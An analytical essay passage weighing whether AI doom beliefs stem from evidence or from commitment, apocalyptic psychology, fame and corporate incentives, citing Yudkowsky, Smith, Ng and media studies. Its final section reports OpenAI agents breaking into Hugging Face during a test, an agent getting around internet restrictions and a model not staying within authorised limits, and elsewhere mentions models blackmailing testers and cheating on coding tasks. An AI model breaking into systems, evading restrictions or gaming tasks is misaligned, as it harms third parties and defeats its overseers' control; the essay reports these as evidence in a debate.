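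A second charge against Yudkowsky is that his main conclusion hasn't changed. A forum commenter defending Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues that he and MIRI formed their core views around 2005 and kept them despite the success of deep learning, in which engineers train large networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand. If someone's conclusion stays the same when the technology is completely different from what he imagined, it may have depended less on the details than on a more general idea, such as that people can't control a mind far more capable than their own if its goals differ from theirs. Deep learning doesn't refute that idea, although it may change how likely the goals are to differ. Yudkowsky has also become much more pessimistic. He recalls putting the probability of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was writing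 as if extinction were virtually certain.

Yudkowsky replies that he publicly reversed the mission of his institute, MIRI, twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. MIRI confirms in a 2024 strategy update that it originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to its history of itself, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that getting such an AI to have human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to solving it. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. It has since switched to raising the alarm about the race to build superintelligent AI, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*.

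The first reversal is evidence that Yudkowsky can abandon a public commitment, since he had founded an organisation to speed AI up. But it happened before he had committed himself to AI pessimism, so it can't show how he handles that commitment. The reversal was also incomplete. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute's formal mission from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it still planned to build advanced AI. And as Garfinkel understands it, Yudkowsky was originally in a hurry largely because he feared that nanotechnology would destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. He changed his mind about which technology threatened humanity and which could save it, but he expected a catastrophe both before and after.

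The second reversal was hard in a different way, because MIRI had to admit that about two decades of technical work were not going to solve the problem in time. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* accepts that MIRI gave up its plan to build a safe superintelligence itself mainly because of new evidence about the technical difficulty, but argues that people had good enough arguments to reject the plan from the start. Violet Hour frames the question as whether the plan was a reasonable bet that failed or a mistake in reasoning. Either way, people at MIRI could abandon the plan without lowering their estimate of the danger, and its failure gave them a reason to raise that estimate.

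The two reversals are therefore evidence that Yudkowsky can change his mind in public, but only weak evidence against a commitment to alarm, because he became more alarmed both times. They don't establish such a commitment either. If the evidence did get worse twice, an unbiased person would also have become more alarmed both times, and two changes are far too few for the statistical tests of revision that researchers have proposed. A large public revision downward after good news would be much better evidence against a commitment to alarm.

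### Could any observation count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Their November 2025 essay responds to the book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and colleagues take the book's central claim to be that AIs trained with anything like current methods will end up with alien goals and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They object that this theory only makes predictions about future superintelligent systems, so nothing that today's systems do can count against it. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. He could be, but they argue that the same is true of anyone who does something kind, so there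 is no reason to suspect him without specific evidence.

They also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, which includes AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They consider these failings human-like, and therefore poor evidence of alien goals. A reader replied that driving people to delusion and suicide seems at least somewhat alien. Another answered that if the worry is now about human-like goals, that is a different argument that needs its own defence.

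The best reply to the charge is that both sides expect weak AI systems to behave well most of the time. An engineer who warns that a bridge will carry cars but collapse under a train isn't refuted when cars cross safely, because she predicted that too. Pessimists expect good behavior from weak systems because engineers can correct the failures they see and a weak system gains nothing by rebelling. They think the danger comes when a system is so strong that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure. Nobody could run that test and then revise the theory, which makes the claim hard to check but doesn't make it false. Pessimists can also say that they made risky predictions compared with people who thought general AI was impossible in our lifetimes, but they made few that would distinguish them from optimists who also expected general AI.

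If Yudkowsky and Soares are right to cite the incidents, an absence of incidents would also have counted against the theory. Suppose that someone who accepts the theory would have given a 90% chance of seeing such incidents by now, and someone who rejects it would have given 60%. Seeing them multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1.5. Seeing none would have been strong evidence against it, dividing the odds by four, because the chance of that result was 10% if the theory is true and 40% if it is false. I made up these percentages, but the main problem is that people seldom write theirs down beforehand. Anyone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any result look like support.

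The bridge comparison also raises a problem for pessimists. We would believe the engineer because her theory of steel had already predicted how other bridges behave. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with this kind of support, not for an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Without such a theory, the reply shows that a catastrophe is possible, and perhaps quite likely, but it doesn't justify putting the chance above 95%. The lack of one also leaves more room for a commitment to influence the estimate, because Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning is looser where evidence is scarce.

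### Optimists have made predictions too

Optimists who have publicly dismissed the danger face the same pull. Someone who called the fear of AI silly for ten years could accept that an unforeseeable breakthrough had made AI dangerous, but it would be much harder to accept that he had mocked a sound argument. The founders of Mechanize would have to disown both an essay and a company. The forum commenter who defended them guesses that they formed their views before they started it, which would make money a less likely origin for those views, but they have since acted on them, and that is how a commitment effect begins. (Readers of the essay also argued about which side had more money at stake.)

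The optimists' theory is also hard to refute. They argue that developers make AI safe by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. An optimist can treat almost any incident as one more problem that developers found in time to fix, just as a pessimist can treat almost any good behaviour as a product of training. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which failures, short of a catastrophe, would convince them that developers weren't fixing problems fast enough.

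People sometimes abandon views they have committed to. Geoffrey Hinton once thought human-level AI was far off, but he changed his mind after decades of work in the field, even though the change made that work look more dangerous.

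## Is fear of AI a form of apocalyptic belief?

Critics think AI pessimists tell a story like Dorothy Martin's, in which a power far greater than ours is coming and the few who understand this must warn everyone else. Some critics mean only that the stories are alike, while others mean that both beliefs have the same psychological causes, and that people believe in AI doom because they fear death or because expecting the end gives their lives a purpose. Critics can show that the stories are alike by comparing texts, but they need evidence about the people who hold these beliefs to show that the psychology is the same.

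### What the stories have in common

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made one of the best-known comparisons in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. He asked the audience to imagine visitors in robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, their case seems airtight. Someone taking the inside view would judge the arguments on their merits, while someone taking the outside view would notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski knew how easily a good story could convince him. In his twenties, radio interviews with conspiracy theorists sometimes made him pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. AI scenarios gave him the same feeling, and he wondered whether very clever people are especially vulnerable to "religious conversion"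 about AI risk.

Cegłowski also calls the belief "Religion 2.0", with a promise of immortality and a God that people build themselves, according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reproduced, he objects that anyone who thinks trillions of future lives depend on AI can't rationally work on malaria, war or child hunger instead.

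Sigal Samuel of Vox makes a related argument in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She found Yudkowsky and Soares's book persuasive until she read the case that AI is a normal technology, which then seemed compelling too. She found it strangely hard to keep both views in mind at once, and compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She argues that each side has a worldview in which assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another, so a faulty part is hard to spot from outside. Her charge is milder than Cegłowski's and applies to both sides.

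The religious comparison fits some optimists at least as well as it fits pessimists. In his work on "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of history. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world and expected God to replace it with a new one, where resurrected people would live forever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, people upload their minds into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees that this will happen. Geraci's parallel is therefore mostly with heaven, so an investor who expects AI to abolish disease, poverty and death fits it better than a researcher who expects everyone to die.

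Some people both hope for and fear superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky told Samuel that it is humanity's only chance of ever colonising the galaxies. He still thinks people could in principle build it safely, though nobody knows how. If the religious form of a belief counts against it, that applies to his fear and also to the hopes of the people racing to build the technology. This would favour the view Samuel calls "normalist", that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet.

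### Why a likeness doesn't reveal a motive

Cegłowski began his talk with an apocalyptic-sounding fear from 1945, when someone asked before the first atomic bomb test whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern because nitrogen atoms release energy when they fuse, and the reaction might have sustained itself. Physicists at Los Alamos analyzed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. The fear's resemblance to apocalyptic belief was not evidence about whether nitrogen would burn, even though a critic could have accurately pointed out that a small group of brilliant men in a remote compound were worried they would destroy the world by fire.

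Warnings about AI can resemble apocalyptic beliefs without having the same cause. Writers on AI may have borrowed images from an older apocalyptic tradition, as Geraci thinks they did, and still have independent reasons for their forecasts. The resemblance can also come from the subject itself. Anyone who warns of a danger that could kill everyone, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, will describe a coming end, a public that isn't paying attention and an urgent need to act. Even the demand that people put AI risk before all other problems, which Cegłowski objects to, follows from the size of the stakes if the premises are true.

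The outside view still gives a newcomer a reason to start with a low estimate of the chance of AI doom, because so many people have confidently predicted the end of the world and been wrong. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. People looking back will find only failures, whether or not the next prediction is sound. But the failures do show that people can be certain about the end of the world without good evidence.

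Climate scientists also warn of fires, floods and deadly heat, and we don't dismiss their warnings because the Book of Revelation describes similar disasters. Their models predicted warming decades ago, and measured temperatures have largely matched those predictions. AI pessimists have no comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, which is a better reason to doubt a confident estimate of AI doom than its religious tone.

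### Smith's account of where the fear comes from

Michael "Valentine" Smith suggests addiction as a mechanism for the fear. He joined the rationalists in 2011, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and left in 2018. In his LessWrong profile, he writes that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

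He set out his theory most carefully in mid-2025, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. It starts from something his father used to say. His parents had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later that overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug or the end of the Mayan calendar would bring disaster. His father thought that people who can't face their own death suppress the fear, which then affects how they see the whole world. They notice a plausible problem, turn it into a threat to everyone's existence, and end up caring more that it is existential than that anyone solves it.

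Smith came to doubt that death explains all of it, and proposed that some very clever people carry pain from infancy, before they had words or even a sense of time. On Smith's theory, if a baby badly needed to be held and nobody held him, the pain becomes part of how reality looks to him as an adult. A baby cries to get attention, and the adult does the same by using all his intelligence to describe the world as horrifying. When he meets others like him, they agree that the situation is terrible. This feels a little like being heard, but nobody has comforted him, so he has to cry louder. The group's descriptions then grow more dire, whatever is happening in the world.

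A friend of Smith's compared the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Smith thinks talk about AI may work the same way, with the end always seeming imminent. He also remembers rationalist parties in the 2010s where conversation kept drifting to infinite torture and other horrors, most of which he considers irrelevant to anything anyone could do.

In an earlier and much blunter post, Smith compared the process to alcoholism. He argued that working on AI strategy distracts people from an inner pain without treating it, so they keep coming back. He suggested that a rough sign of this is a racing heart when nothing the person does in the next few minutes could affect their survival, because the body must then be responding to something other than its surroundings. His proposed cure was to stop and notice the feeling in the body, a little at a time.

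Smith's own experience seems to have persuaded him. At a retreat in about 2015, he was explaining to a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't understand everything Smith was saying, but that Smith seemed upset, and asked if he could hug him. Smith started crying. He still thought his ideas were sensible, but he saw that underneath them he had simply been upset.

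Smith's best guess is that pessimists exaggerate a real danger, and that this distorts their view of what to do about it. He says he isn't committed to the part about infancy, which he offers as one example of how a group could become fixated on a prediction of doom for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is true.

His readers suggested other mechanisms. One thought the end of the world is a good excuse for overdue bills and dirty dishes. Another thought people who work on a strange problem are lonely, and that worrying together about a nearby deadline gives them company. *Varieties of doom*, another LessWrong post, describes doom as a set of interlocking scenarios and says that people who stop believing in one move their anxiety to another. These accounts predict different things. For instance, making friends outside the field should ease loneliness but not pain from infancy.

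### The check in January 2028

Smith knew that pessimists were unlikely to accept his theory immediately, so he proposed a date to revisit it. If the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", he wants the community to pause and ask whether something other than evidence is driving its alarm. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance so he can't talk himself out of selling later. He chose 2028 because people could by then check the specific predictions of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

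Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that few expected anything terrible by 2028. By his rough count, the date made no sense for about 80% of recorded predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. By mid-2025, he put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028, and his timelines were about a year longer than they had been a year earlier.

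A small calculation supports Habryka's objection. Ruth puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 40%. If 5 of those 40 percentage points fall before 2028 and humanity survives to January 2028, her estimate should drop only to about 37% (35 points out of the remaining 95). She could reason perfectly and still sound almost as alarmed as before. Another reader added that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that powerful AI is further off, but not that it will be harmless when it comes.

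Smith admitted that he hadn't known how far in the future most of the predictions were set, and that he had failed to engage with them. But he had never expected 2028 to look fine, because his theory predicts that things will look even more dire by then. He wanted to know how pessimists could tell whether the world was getting worse or just their mood. If nobody could tell for at least ten years, he said, it would start to sound like astrology.

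Another weakness of the check is that it only applies if little has changed. If AI has advanced a lot by January 2028, pessimists will have good reasons for alarm, and no one will be able to tell whether old pain also contributes. One reader predicted that both sides would feel vindicated. Smith would conclude that rationalists never change their minds about doom, and the rationalists that they were right to ignore a deadline they had never accepted.

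### Readers who don't recognise themselves

Several readers replied that the description didn't fit them. One, who found AI catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible, said he didn't feel particularly scared and kept drifting toward optimism until OpenAI did something attention-grabbing and he had to check whether he had been wrong to relax. Another considered himself grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, but expected powerful AI much later than they did. A third had lived with an anxiety disorder all his life but wasn't very worried about AI.

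Smith replied to the traumatised reader that most trauma doesn't turn people into alcoholics either, and that a fixation on AI may require a particular injury, particular habits of coping and the right opportunity. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory no longer predicts which unhappy people will become pessimists.

These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, since under Smith's theory people can't see the process from inside. As an example, he cited an experiment in which cold water in one ear reportedly made patients give up absurd beliefs for a few minutes, after which they denied having done so. Yudkowsky tried the cold water and reported no notable change, and others pointed out that this was what the theory predicted. But if people can't observe their own motives, Smith's conclusion that he had been addicted to fear is no more reliable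 than another reader's report that she isn't.

A more serious complaint is that this kind of account could explain away any concern. A reader of Smith's earlier post noted that the same reasoning would imply that Red Sox fans are addicted to suffering, and would treat their denials as expected. Another reader brought up Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to believe it. A third wrote that building a superintelligence without a reliable way to control it is dangerous regardless of how Geoffrey Hinton was treated as a baby.

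Smith replied that he wasn't assuming the pessimists were wrong. He wanted both sides to identify evidence that would distinguish his theory from theirs, then look for it. This reply answers the charge of Bulverism against his 2025 post, although the charge applies better to his earlier post, which told stressed readers that they were hallucinating. It also applies to anyone who goes further than Smith does and uses his theory to lower an estimate of AI risk without examining the arguments.

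One reader recalled that people told him to calm down at the start of the covid pandemic, and that an acquaintance advised him not to think about the virus if he wanted to stay healthy. Some people who worried early were surely anxious by temperament, but the virus still killed millions. Smith himself made a similar point with the example of someone who has a panic attack in a burning building. The panic will make it harder for her to get out, and proving to her that the building is on fire won't calm her.

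### Could anything tell Smith's two worlds apart?

Smith asked readers to picture two worlds. In one, humanity is heading for an AI catastrophe. In the other, people are unconsciously terrified, project their terror onto AI and confirm one another's fears. He claimed that hardly any argument for doom, however sound, could show which world we live in, because terrified people would produce compelling arguments too.

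A reader objected that danger and terror aren't alternatives, since both could be present, or neither. The reader wanted to know whether there is danger, and saw terror as a source of error to correct for. Smith agreed with this as an analysis from outside, but answered that people whose judgment is distorted may have to deal with the distortion before they can assess the danger at all.

A persuasive argument for AI doom is weak evidence of danger if frightened people would probably have produced one anyway. Suppose they would produce an equally persuasive argument nine times out of ten if there were no danger, and always if there were. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10%, and then learns only that such an argument exists, should raise that estimate to about 11%. But readers can also check the argument's premises and look for gaps in its reasoning. If the premises are true and the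 reasoning is valid, the conclusion is true regardless of the author's childhood.

Another reader offered two pieces of evidence that fear alone would be unlikely to produce. The first was that many AI experts had signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that took the risk of extinction seriously. Cranks, by contrast, often persuade outsiders with arguments that experts can see are wrong. The second was that AI systems had misbehaved in concrete cases. Smith responded that none of this showed how much of the alarm came from projection. That is true, but the reader was giving reasons to think the belief is correct, not explaining why people hold it. Still, evidence of misbehaviour is strongest when it comes from researchers with no prior stake in the answer.

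Testing the motive would require studying the pessimists themselves. One reader proposed using the PANAS, a standard mood questionnaire, or heart-rate data from smartwatches to see whether people feel worse once someone convinces them of the danger. A link between distress and high estimates of the danger wouldn't settle much, because learning that you may die soon is distressing. The same reader's better idea was to see whether people who take up a practice that improves their mental health also become less likely to believe in the danger. A stronger test would offer anxiety treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group of anxious pessimists. If Smith is right, the treated half should lower their estimates even though they have learned nothing new about AI. If they feel better but their estimates don't change, their fear was probably a result of the belief. The researchers would also have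 to check that treatment didn't make people more relaxed about every risk, including those they had judged correctly.

One test is to look at what people choose to talk about. One reader argued that predicting when AI will arrive is far more gripping than useful for strategy, while studying the inner workings of AI systems is more useful than gripping. People driven by fear would then spend too much time on the gripping subjects. His impression was that Smith was right about one group in AI safety, probably the majority, and wrong about another. He gave no counts, and people who have to choose a career or draft a law may have good reasons to care about when AI will arrive.

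### What surveys of the public have found

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure end-of-world beliefs in the general population. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in total, then a preregistered study with 1,409, and validated the questionnaire among Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime. People's answers predicted how they perceived five kinds of global risk, one of them technological, as well as how much risk they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action.

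This partly supports the critics, because it suggests that a person's general expectations about the end of the world are connected to how she sees particular dangers. But the connection could run in either direction. Someone who has read about AI and expects it to kill everyone by 2040 believes that the world will end soon, even if she had never thought about it before. To find out which belief came first, researchers would have to measure people's expectations before they encountered the arguments about AI and then see who found those arguments convincing. Billet doesn't treat apocalyptic beliefs as irrational. In UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, he says that they affect how people confront real risks whether or not a particular story is accurate, and he lists AI safety among the areas where this matters.

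Religious belief is another possible correlate. In *Apocalypse now?*, a study of 142 undergraduates, the religious students were significantly more likely than the others to think they would witness the end of the world. A 2010 Pew poll cited by Torres (2017) found that 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Religious people should be more prone to AI pessimism if it is another expression of this outlook, but less prone if it is a substitute for religion, as the name "Religion 2.0" suggests. Critics would have to say in advance which result they expect, or they could claim either one as support.

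The evidence on fear of death is hard to reconcile with the theory that Smith took from his father. PsyPost reports five studies by a team including the psychologist Uri Lifshin, in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul accepted end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than people who didn't. The researchers suggest that the belief protects people from the terror of imagining the world's end. By that reasoning, someone who thinks death is final should find AI doom harder to accept, and fear of death would tend to make people dismiss the danger.

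The idea that expecting the end can give life meaning has more support. Kaslon (2019) concluded from two studies that apocalyptic beliefs can do this, particularly for people who lack a sense of meaning or are cynical about the state of the world, but noted that research on the effects of such beliefs is scarce. Billet told DW that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This would fit a safety researcher who hopes her work will help bring about a future without disease or poverty. It may explain how she copes with her estimate of a 40% chance of extinction, but she could have reached that estimate before it gave her any comfort.

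## Does attention reward dramatic claims of AI catastrophe?

Expecting the end of the world may give a person's life meaning, and warning about it publicly may bring fame. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks rewards like fame help explain why some well-informed people warn of human extinction. He gives his reasons in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, that mentions the debate over California's proposed AI safety law, SB-1047.

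Ng lists five incentives for making frightening claims about AI. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors, including those that release models openly. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to excite investors, arguing that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims are also an easy way to draw attention to a person or company. They let companies and politicians present themselves as protecting the public. Finally, new rules create customers for anyone who sells help with following them.

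He also says he has seen people start with mild statements about AI's dangers, get some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Some, he says, then feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. But he adds that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so he usually argues about policies on their merits. He discloses his own sympathies with the AI community and open source.

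People might also have grown more alarmed because AI improved so quickly. The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys doubled between the last two rounds, though respondents don't become famous for answering. The two rounds may have reached different people, so the increase doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds. But to show that praise made someone more alarmist, Ng would still have to compare that person with people who saw the same advances in AI and had no audience.

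Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes a harsher charge in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, written in spring 2023. She says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at least uses apocalyptic talk to sell real products, while Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris sell the panic itself and make their living from it. She also points out that Elon Musk's foundation gave 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a six-month pause in AI training. But Musk was already worried about AI, so we can't tell from his donations whether money makes anyone more pessimistic. Everyone who campaigns full-time against a danger makes a living from warning about it, whether or not the danger is real.

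One former campaigner says that he felt the pull of fame himself. The YouTuber daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, recalls that going viral for saying AI might kill everyone was "intoxicating". He thinks the best-known pessimists mistook their growing fame for a sign that they were right, and that their status now depends on continuing. He still believes that most of them are sincere, as he was. But fame didn't keep him in the movement. He ran his own experiments, decided it wasn't hard to give an AI good values, and left. (He also says that people in AI safety bullied him for disagreeing.)

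### What attention could change

Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher, at first believes the chance of extinction is 15%. She says so in a talk, and hardly anyone notices. In her next talk she says 40%, and a clip of it gets a million views.

She might keep saying 40% in public while still believing 15%, which would be exaggeration. Or she might take the million views as a sign that her claim has merit and, after a year of interviews in which she repeats only the alarming arguments, come to believe 40%. Only then would attention have produced a motivated belief.

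Attention could also raise the numbers that the public hears without changing Ruth's estimate. She says 15% every time, so television producers replace her with a colleague whose estimate has always been 60%. Experts' estimates vary widely, so such a colleague would be easy to find.

The people Ng describes as becoming more alarmist may be exaggerating, or their beliefs may have changed. Daveshap's account is about belief, but it relies on his own experience and guesses about other people. Researchers could tell the three effects apart by collecting anonymous estimates from the same people before and after they became well known, and from similar people who never did.

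### What people click on and share

The best experimental evidence that bad news attracts readers comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Its staff wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

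The effect is small in absolute terms. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so an extra negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 viewers. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reports that a technical fault may have spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the tests. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results barely changed, so the effect still seems to be real.

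Robertson and colleagues also sorted words by emotion. Words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. A headline about human extinction is mainly frightening, so these results don't suggest that it would get more clicks than a calmer one. The researchers think fear may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for private reading.

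The evidence on whether people share negative news more is mixed. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites. Users shared negative articles about 91% more than other articles, with a larger difference on Facebook than on Twitter. This wasn't an experiment, so users may have shared the negative articles more because they reported more important events, although Watson and colleagues adjusted for many features of the articles. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that negativity mostly made no difference to sharing across six countries. Negative news posts got fewer reactions than other posts, and negative political posts also got fewer comments.

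In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people to study how an audience's reactions affect what people post. They counted a tweet as moral outrage if the writer responded to a perceived wrong with emotions like anger or disgust and wanted to blame or punish someone. When people got twice as many likes and shares as usual for outrage, they expressed 2 to 3% more of it the next day. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, so the increase may not continue day after day.

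Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each to test whether the feedback caused the change. Participants repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post on a simulated network, with an incentive to collect likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants gradually chose them more often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those, so an audience can teach people to sound calm as well as outraged.

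A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 15% isn't expressing outrage, but one who says that AI companies are gambling with our children's lives probably is. Among politically engaged users, feedback had a smaller effect on negative tweets in general than on outrage, and among other users it had no effect on negative tweets. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured what people wrote, not what they felt, and participants in the experiments could post a tweet without agreeing with it. Their work is good evidence that attention can change what people say, but we can't tell from it whether people come to believe what they say.

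### Are warnings about AI any different?

There are reasons to expect journalists to favour claims of AI doom. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a general review of incentives in the media and psychology, newsrooms give more prominence to events that are very negative, large and unexpected. A respected scientist's claim that AI may kill everyone has all three qualities.

News coverage became more alarming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles containing language that signals danger, such as talk of warnings or risky situations, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. But these percentages cover every kind of danger, and journalists may have written more about danger because millions of people had started using the technology.

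Audience data don't clearly show that claims of doom attract more attention than other content about AI. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), a study of online videos, found that discussions of existential risk attracted a lot of engagement, but so did videos about creative and practical uses. Videos about the future tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers, possibly because viewers found them too abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A commenter wondered what the ranking meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. The ranking is evidence that a book with an extreme title can sell, but we can't know how it would have sold under a milder one.

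Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran an experiment on alarming claims about AI with 10,800 participants (as reported in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's current harms. This suggests that alarming claims can persuade people who read them, but it doesn't show whether people would choose to read them over reassuring ones.

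These findings about general news have not been tested on claims of AI doom. None of these studies randomly showed readers an alarming or a reassuring headline for the same AI story and counted the clicks, as Upworthy did with other subjects. A news site could easily run that experiment. It could also test whether the wording matters more than the number, for example by comparing "AI could kill us all" with "Researchers put the chance of AI extinction at 10%".

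### Do AI companies use doom as marketing?

Weiss-Blatt criticizes Altman on the grounds that fear makes his products seem powerful. She compares this to the debate about social media, when critics' claim that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything also appealed to advertisers. Similarly, an investor who hears that OpenAI may build a machine that could replace humanity may conclude that its shares are undervalued.

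Swoboda and colleagues think fear of AI catastrophe probably followed the investment in AI. ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and people then worried more about existential risk because companies were developing AI faster. If the fear had been the main cause of the AI boom, we would expect it to have come first. Some founders may still have used it to raise funds, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom.

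Another version of the charge, made in an essay in Undark, is that warnings save companies money, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs much less than dealing with the harm their products already do. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is evidence against the simplest form of this idea, that the public forgets about current harms after hearing about extinction. Politicians and funders might still neglect those harms, but the experiment didn't test this. Swoboda and colleagues also note that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

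In a June 2026 post, *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He was responding to a report in which Anthropic discussed AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

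But a company could believe its warnings and still keep building AI. Ford's customers could avoid a rival's dangerous trucks, but nobody would be safe from a rival's AI that escaped control. Suppose a company's executives put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they quit and 17% if they stay and make the industry more careful. They would then have a sincere reason to stay. We should be suspicious of that reasoning because it supports the profitable choice, but the motivated belief would be the executives' confidence in their own good influence, not their fear of AI.

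A reader of Newport's post suggested the simpler explanation that AI companies know about a danger and carry on for the money, as fossil fuel companies did. Another reader thought the comparison far-fetched because fossil fuel companies hid the harm, while AI companies advertise it. We would normally expect a company with a dangerous product to hide the danger, so the warnings need explaining. Possible explanations include marketing and sincere worry.

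Ng's claim about regulation suggests a third incentive. Complying with complicated rules would take a smaller share of a large company's budget than of a start-up's, and restrictions on releasing models openly would hurt rivals that give theirs away. A company could therefore gain from frightening lawmakers even if AI were harmless. But rules that cover only the most powerful models would mostly bind the companies giving the warnings. Ng's one specific example is a prominent supporter of SB-1047 who he says had a conflict of interest involving the business of helping companies comply with rules. Better evidence would be a company that warned about extinction in public while privately lobbying to exempt its own models.

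### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

A few weeks after Newport's post, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, it paused training again after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

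Delays like these hurt a company that competes on having the newest model. If OpenAI's executives considered their products harmless and talked about danger only to impress investors, they could have kept talking and released the model without delay. The delays are therefore good evidence against the crudest version of the claim that the warnings are marketing.

They are much weaker evidence that the executives believe in AI extinction. OpenAI was responding to failures that had already happened, and any company would hesitate to sell software that might break into other people's computers, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. A US senator had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. A company can withdraw a dangerous product without believing that it threatens civilisation. The August pause was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted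 its largest planned training run on 28 August.

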